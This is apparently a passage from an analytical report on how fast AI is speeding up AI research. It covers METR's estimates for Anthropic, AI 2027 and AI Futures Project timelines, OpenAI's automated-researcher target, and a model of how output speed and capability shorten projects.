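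Outsiders also can't reproduce the measurement from released models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By the time of METR's assessment, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small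 sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

By Amdahl's law, if AI made staff 12 times as productive but research only 1.7 times as fast, the work it sped up originally took about 44% of research time. Even infinite productivity on that work would then make research only about 1.8 times as fast. If staff were instead three times as productive, with the same research speedup, that work originally took about 60% of the time, and the limit would be 2.5 times. For a given research speedup, a smaller productivity gain so far therefore leaves more room for the feedback loop to strengthen.

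This calculation assumes that AI never takes over the remaining work, and METR expects bottlenecks to slow progress less than the calculation implies. METR saw no convincing evidence that training compute, experiment compute, data or a shortage of better algorithms would become a serious bottleneck within 12 months, though it changed its view during the assessment and may have missed something. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

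METR also thinks Anthropic's public reporting has been too cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### When the loop would sustain itself

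Even if AI speeds up research, the feedback loop can still slow down. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so each generation of models may need more research than the last. The loop sustains itself only if research speed grows more from one generation to the next than the amount of research needed does.

Suppose the current generation of AI models takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation needs 30% more research than the one before. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, the next takes 12 × 1.3 / 1.5 = 10.4 months. The two after that take 9.0 and 7.8 months, and development keeps accelerating. If each generation makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next three take 13.0, 14.1 and 15.3 months, so progress slows even though AI still saves time. Without these speedups, the next two generations would take 15.6 and 20.3 months.

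Faster generation can't meet this condition for long by itself. Suppose researchers spend 20% of their time waiting for a model to write. Making the model ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of 1.22, and another tenfold increase adds only 2%. With the same growth in difficulty, the next two generations would take 12.8 and 16.3 months, even if engineers made the model ten times faster each time. Greater capability can keep the loop going longer, because a better agent can take over decisions that people make now or find experiments that need fewer chips.

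METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic meets the condition. One doubling of the pace could be the start of continuing acceleration or a one-time gain from adopting useful agents. Growth in staff and computing power also sustains progress independently of the loop. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". If the loop is strong enough, the pace should rise again with the next few models, even if the company's computing power grows no faster than before.

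## Forecasts that combine speed and capability

The simplest forecast extends the trend in time horizons and leaves out both output speed and AI's help with research. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times from 16 hours to reach it.

| Doubling time | Time needed | One-month horizon reached |
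|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | Early 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | Mid-2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |

The starting value is uncertain because METR had few tasks that long and its confidence interval was wide. It also applies only to tidy tasks, at a 50% success rate. The next table keeps the doubling time at four months and changes only the starting value.

| Starting point | One-month horizon reached |
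|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success, top of the interval (55 hours) | October 2026 |
| METR's tasks, 50% success, central value (16 hours) | May 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 50% success, bottom of the interval (8.5 hours) | September 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success (about 4 hours) | January 2028 |
| OpenAI researchers' own tasks, 50% success (about 2 hours in October 2026) | Late 2028 |
| The same tasks, 80% success, by Naam's estimate (16 minutes) | Late 2029 |

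Changing the starting point therefore moves the date by three years, more than changing the doubling time does. Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length above 30 minutes, which gives some support for extending the line. But his data include hardly any tasks beyond 16 hours, where the forecast begins. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November should provide a better base. Even so, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress on automatically checked tasks carries over to other work.

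Forecasters also disagree about how long an AI's time horizon must be to automate software engineering. For AI 2027, Eli Lifland thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of about ten years on tasks like METR's, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. A horizon that starts at four hours and doubles every four months would reach six weeks in spring 2028 and ten years in spring 2030.

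### How AI 2027 treats speed

In AI 2027's timelines forecast, a superhuman coder must work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, so Lifland and Jurkovic treated speed as a further requirement after an AI can do the work. Their more detailed method starts from an AI that has mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks of up to eight hours, and adds up the months needed for everything it still lacks. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The figures are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

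| What the AI still lacks | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

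Cost and speed make up 16% to 18% of each column's total, so even a free and instantaneous model would remove only about a sixth of that total. The forecasters disagree most about work without ready-made tests, where FutureSearch's estimate is three times Lifland's and six times Jurkovic's. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* also examines what still separates an AI that can write about 500 lines in a controlled setting from one that does all the coding in AI research at 30 times the best engineer's speed.

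In December 2025, Lifland added a correction to the speed estimate. He had reasoned from falling costs, and said he should have considered tokens per second, tokens per task and price per token separately. He also assumed that making agents 30 times faster is equivalent to having 30², or 900, times as many of them. Because the forecast also requires 30 times as many copies, the total requirement becomes 30 × 900 = 27,000 times as much parallel labour. On that basis, he would have estimated 0.7 years from the trend on RE-Bench, or 1.9 years from the trend in token prices, instead of 6.9 months. The price trend gives a longer estimate because a thirtyfold fall in price had brought only about twice the tokens per second. Lifland gives no measurement to support squaring the speed, although the result depends heavily on it.

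AI 2027 gives explicit output speeds only in its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean projects that the leading company will run 300,000 copies of its research agents at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. He also calculates how the company could trade copies for speed. With 1,000 specialised chips, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

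The faster arrangement also assumes that communication between chips causes no delay. Dean's model has 250 layers. If each layer required two exchanges between chips, as in Erdil's example of a conventional server, generating 1,350 tokens per second would leave about 1.5 microseconds for each exchange. Each exchange on Erdil's server takes at least 30 microseconds.

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder in March 2027. Together they equal 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, which is nominally the labour of 1.5 million top engineers. Yet even in this very aggressive scenario, the company's algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding.

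### The AI Futures updates

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, now forecasts a different milestone, the "automated coder". This milestone is reached once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition doesn't specify a speed, though a company would presumably make that choice only if the agents were fast and cheap enough.

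In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, the horizon would take about 36 months to grow from Mythos Preview's four hours to a 2,000-hour working year, reaching it in spring 2029. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date therefore depends on progress speeding up. Neither forecaster gave output speed as a reason for his change.

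A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) wrote that a solid trend in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend. In August, the AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred method. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = D × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

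Here u is today's uplift, A is the uplift of an automated coder and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, A = 20 and D = 5, which give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and a forecast of spring 2028. The result is very sensitive to today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a range that METR measured, as roughly a lower bound for u. With u = 1.04, the forecast becomes 44 months, or spring 2030.

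His doubling time of five months relies partly on surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise could come from comparing different people and different averages. His estimate is longer than the surveys imply, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, whose impression was that uplift is doubling more slowly.

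The project also made forecasts from the time horizon and from the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak reason because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Overall, their forecasts moved slightly earlier in August. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

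Uplift captures output speed indirectly, because measured uplift rises whenever a model helps engineers finish sooner, including by running faster. The uplift trend therefore already includes past gains in speed, and a forecaster who multiplied it by a separate speed factor would count them twice.

The August update also put real-world progress at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. thezvi, however, reads METR's November report on Anthropic as putting progress several months ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that the overall pace of improvement had doubled, while the scenario's figures are for algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply half of AI progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed for 2024, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, algorithmic progress at Anthropic would be about 2.6 times the normal pace. The scenario puts it at twice the normal pace with one generation of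 agents and three times with the next, in January 2027. That supports thezvi's reading. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then.

The scenario is well ahead of actual progress on task length. It suggests that by March 2027 AI could succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people years. Going from Mythos Preview's four hours in spring 2026 to two working years by then would have required task length to double about every five weeks.

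### OpenAI's target, slower forecasts and pauses

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It gives no probability of meeting this goal and no required output speed. In the six months before September, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Thirty agents per engineer running around the clock, as in AI 2027's definition, would provide 90 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The definition concerns what a company could run, so the comparison shows only how far actual use is from that scale.

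| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Role of output speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 timelines, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland) and 2033 (FutureSearch) | Part of a combined cost-and-speed hurdle |
| Dean, April 2025 | Copies and speed of research agents | 2027 | Explicit, in tokens per second |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | Not a stated input |
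| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly sooner than in April | Only through measured uplift |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated researcher | Target of March 2028 | None stated |

FutureSearch's median of 2033 is the latest here, and its forecasters put at least a 10% probability on dates after 2050. Naam finds that the time horizon of OpenAI's models on real work has grown slowly in recent releases, which is a reason to take such late dates seriously.

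Pauses in training or release would push back all these dates. AI 2027 assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, and the AI Futures Project now says its dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI has already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. When it later restricted work on its Astra model, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A pause confined to one model may therefore delay the field by less time than the pause lasts. Pausing only a model's release would delay automation at other companies while the developer continued to use the model internally.

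### An illustrative model of one project

None of the forecasts of automated coding above shows directly what happens when a model becomes both faster and more capable. A simple formula for the time a project takes can illustrate it:

T = H + (N / v + U) / p

People spend a total time of H on the project. In each attempt, the agent writes N tokens at a speed of v and spends U waiting for tools. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, so the agent needs 1 / p attempts on average. In an invented example, people spend 6 hours, each attempt takes 2 million tokens and 5 hours of tool time, the model writes 50 tokens per second, and half of the attempts succeed.

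| Model | Project time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 38.2 hours | 1 |
| Faster (v = 1,000) | 17.1 hours | 2.2 |
| More capable (p = 0.9, H = 2 hours) | 19.9 hours | 1.9 |
| Both | 8.2 hours | 4.7 |

In this example, the speed and capability gains together make the project 4.7 times as fast, more than the 4.3 times expected from multiplying their separate effects. The more capable model reduced human time to a third but the number of attempts only to five ninths. Generation therefore took up a larger share of the remaining time, so speeding it up saved a larger share too.

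That result depends on the assumed fall in human time. The speed-up from faster output is:

(H × p + U + N / v₁) / (H × p + U + N / v₂)

where v₁ is the old speed and v₂ the new one. Capability makes speed more valuable only if it lowers H × p, which here falls from 3 hours to 1.8. Suppose instead that people still spend 6 hours deciding what they want and reviewing the result, however good the model is. H × p then rises to 5.4 hours. The two improvements together make the project 3.1 times as fast, less than the 3.6 that multiplying their separate effects would give.

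### When very high speed matters

In the original example, raising the speed of the more capable model from 1,000 to 17,000 tokens per second saves only about 0.6 hours, because tools and people account for nearly all of the remaining time. Alderson thinks very good models could well run at 500 tokens per second or more, at reasonable prices, in 2027. The project would take 8.8 hours at 500 tokens per second, so a fairly ordinary improvement in hardware would provide most of the time savings possible from a faster model in this example.

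Changing the tool time and the number of tokens gives a different picture. All rows use the more capable model.

| Tokens per attempt | Tool time per attempt | At 50 tokens/s | At 1,000 | At 17,000 | Gain from 1,000 to 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20 hours | 36.6 h | 24.8 h | 24.3 h | 1.02 times |
| 2 million | 5 hours | 19.9 h | 8.2 h | 7.6 h | 1.08 times |
| 2 million | 30 minutes | 14.9 h | 3.2 h | 2.6 h | 1.2 times |
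| 100 million | 5 hours | 625 h | 38.4 h | 9.4 h | 4.1 times |
| 100 million | 30 minutes | 620 h | 33.4 h | 4.4 h | 7.6 times |

Very high speed matters when the agent has to write an enormous amount in sequence. Generation takes half the project's time at a speed of N / (U + H × p). With five hours of tool time, that speed is about 82 tokens per second for 2 million tokens and about 4,100 for 100 million. Above that speed, even an instant model would cut the project's time by less than half.

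Writing a hundred million tokens per attempt is extreme today. In the experiments by Liu, Mang and colleagues, even sessions of that size consisted mostly of text that the agents reread. Longer tasks could lead agents to write that much, but only if they can't divide the writing among parallel copies.

An agent could also use its speed to reason more. Suppose that writing 20 million tokens per attempt raises the success rate of the less capable model in the example from 50% to 62.5%, in line with AISI's results on software benchmarks. The extra reasoning would shorten the project from 16.1 hours to 14.5 at 17,000 tokens per second, but lengthen it from 17.1 hours to 22.9 at 1,000 tokens per second. At the slower speed, two copies working in parallel without the extra reasoning would finish in 13.4 hours, if their attempts were independent and tests could identify the correct one.

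### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true of real code. It also assumes that tests detect every failure without using any human time. If people had to spend two of their six hours reviewing each attempt, the faster but less capable model would take 19.1 hours instead of 17.1.

Tool time may not stay constant either. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on AI-assisted chip design, Wang (2026) warns that an agent can produce more versions than engineers or checking tools can process. The number of accepted changes may then fall even as the number of versions rises. In the formula, U would grow with v. Software tests usually take less time than checks on a chip design, but a team with a shared test system could have the same backlog.

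The formula also ignores the time the model spends reading input and waiting for its first token. It adds human and machine time as if they never overlapped. It counts hours of work rather than elapsed time, although six hours of a person's work may be spread over a week of meetings. The row with both improvements depends on one model being both fast and capable, but so far the fastest models have been less capable than the best ones.

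The August uplift formula can roughly convert a speed gain into months. If faster output raised coding uplift from 2 to 2.5, an automated coder would arrive about three months sooner at a five-month doubling time. On the much more generous assumption that everything engineers do speeds up by the 2.2 times in the example, uplift would rise to about 4.5 and the automated coder would arrive about nine months sooner. A single jump in speed moves the date only once. For the date to keep getting earlier, speed would have to keep rising faster than it did in the years the trend is based on, and each increase would have to save a useful amount of time.

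### Measurements that would shift the forecast

| Measurement | Where it stood in late 2026 | What would bring the date forward |
|---|---|---|
| Success on real work without help | Over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention | Far fewer interventions on tasks of the same length |
| Time horizon on long, untidy tasks | Weak evidence beyond 16 hours | Doublings that get shorter on tasks of weeks or months |
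| Coding uplift | Estimates from 1.04 to 12, many from surveys | Controlled measurements that keep rising |
| Output speed of the best models | The highest published speeds come from weaker or older models | Independent tests of a leading model above 1,000 tokens per second |
| Tool time in everyday work | About 60% of agents' response time in one group's logs | Faster tests, or fewer repeated runs |
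| Time from request to accepted change | Gains shrink between writing and release | Releases that grow as fast as code |

The opposite results would push the date back. Of these measurements, uplift is especially easy to misread. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. The share of working days on which a contributor's work would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

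The most direct test of the combined claim would run the same model at two speeds on the same real projects and record how long each project took, including human time. Anthropic's fast version of Claude Opus 4.6, which runs at 2.5 times the ordinary speed, made this comparison possible. With the starting values above, the formula predicts that the fast version would cut a project from 38.2 hours to 24.9, a speedup of about 1.5 times. A measured speedup close to 2.5 would mean that tools and people delay agents much less than the example assumes, while one close to 1 would leave little reason to include output speed in the forecast.
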